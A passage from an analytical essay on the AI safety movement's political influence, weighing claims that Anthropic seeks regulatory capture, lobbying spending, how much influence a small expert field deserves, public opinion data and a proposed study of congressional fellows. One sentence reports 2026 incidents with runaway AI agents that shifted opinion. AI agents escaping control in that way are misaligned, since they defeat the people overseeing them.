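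The waiting period doesn't obviously favour the leader. If one company is three months ahead of its rival and only the leader's model is strong enough to trigger a 90-day wait, the rival catches up. If both have to wait before every new generation, the leader keeps its three-month lead but doesn't extend it. The rule would help Anthropic most if Anthropic were ahead when it came into force and everyone else had to obey it too.

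In support of the fourth premise, critics can cite the $40 million for Public First Action, Matheny's former role as an Anthropic trustee, and the evaluators whose funders own Anthropic shares. Anthropic plainly spends money to get regulation, but a company might do that either to keep rivals out or because its leaders were frightened. OpenAI's president and two of the industry's largest investors spent heavily against regulation, which would be odd if they thought it would protect the leading companies, though they may have thought it would protect only Anthropic.

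Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true. Airlines with good safety records gain when the government grounds careless ones, but so do passengers. A lawmaker who suspects capture could keep the tests but change who benefits by letting officials choose the evaluators, having the government pay small companies' costs, and writing the thresholds without Anthropic's help. If Anthropic then lost interest in the law, that would be good evidence for Sacks's view. Anthropic's record is mixed so far, since the organisers of November's statement against the company say it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

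Some people in the safety movement have the opposite worry. Kokotajlo told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* that many of its members risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt those companies.

### What proportionate influence would mean

A few people from the very small field of AI safety helped to draft a presidential order. That is far too much influence if influence should depend on a group's size, but governments don't usually set technical rules on that basis. A few hundred cryptographers largely decide how banks protect their customers' data, and people accept this because other experts can check the mathematics and everybody can see whether the data is stolen.

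A fairer standard is that a group's influence should match the evidence it can show to people who don't already agree with it. Its funding should be easy to find, and officials should also hear from its critics and from the people the rules affect. By this standard, the fellowships and the RAND grants were a problem mainly because Washington had few other AI experts to consult. An official in 2023 could easily have got all her advice from people one foundation supported. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, complains that the money on both sides has since polarised the debate and drawn attention away from civil rights.

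The community's defenders say that it was simply early. They say it had warned about the subject for years before events made it urgent, and governments then turned to those who had already thought about it. The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in the 1980s. Advocates keep a proposal ready for years, and politicians pick up an existing one when a crisis makes them look for a solution.

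Public opinion fits this account fairly well. Donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions, yet in April 2026 a marketing group sympathetic to the cause found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised study of 3,467 British adults in which extinction was the harm that least increased people's willingness to act. It also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which got more than 1,800 signatures. In November voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, a subject the community had hardly campaigned on.

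The summer's incidents with runaway AI agents and Coxon's resignation changed opinion more in weeks than donors' grants had in years. But the community's influence is hard to separate completely from these events, because people with ties to it investigated the incidents, and Coxon may have had such ties himself. The community probably had little effect on when governments decided to act, but a good deal on what they then did. For example, after ChatGPT made Biden's staff want an executive order, RAND had text to offer them.

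Horizon's placements could provide a better test. Suppose 40 congressional offices asked for a fellow in 2024 and 20 got one. Since all 40 were interested in AI, a researcher could compare how many bills on loss of control each group sponsored before and after the summer of 2026. If offices with a fellow had sponsored ten before that summer and the others two, the fellows probably made a difference. If the two groups had sponsored about the same number before the summer and both sponsored far more after it, events caused most of the increase.
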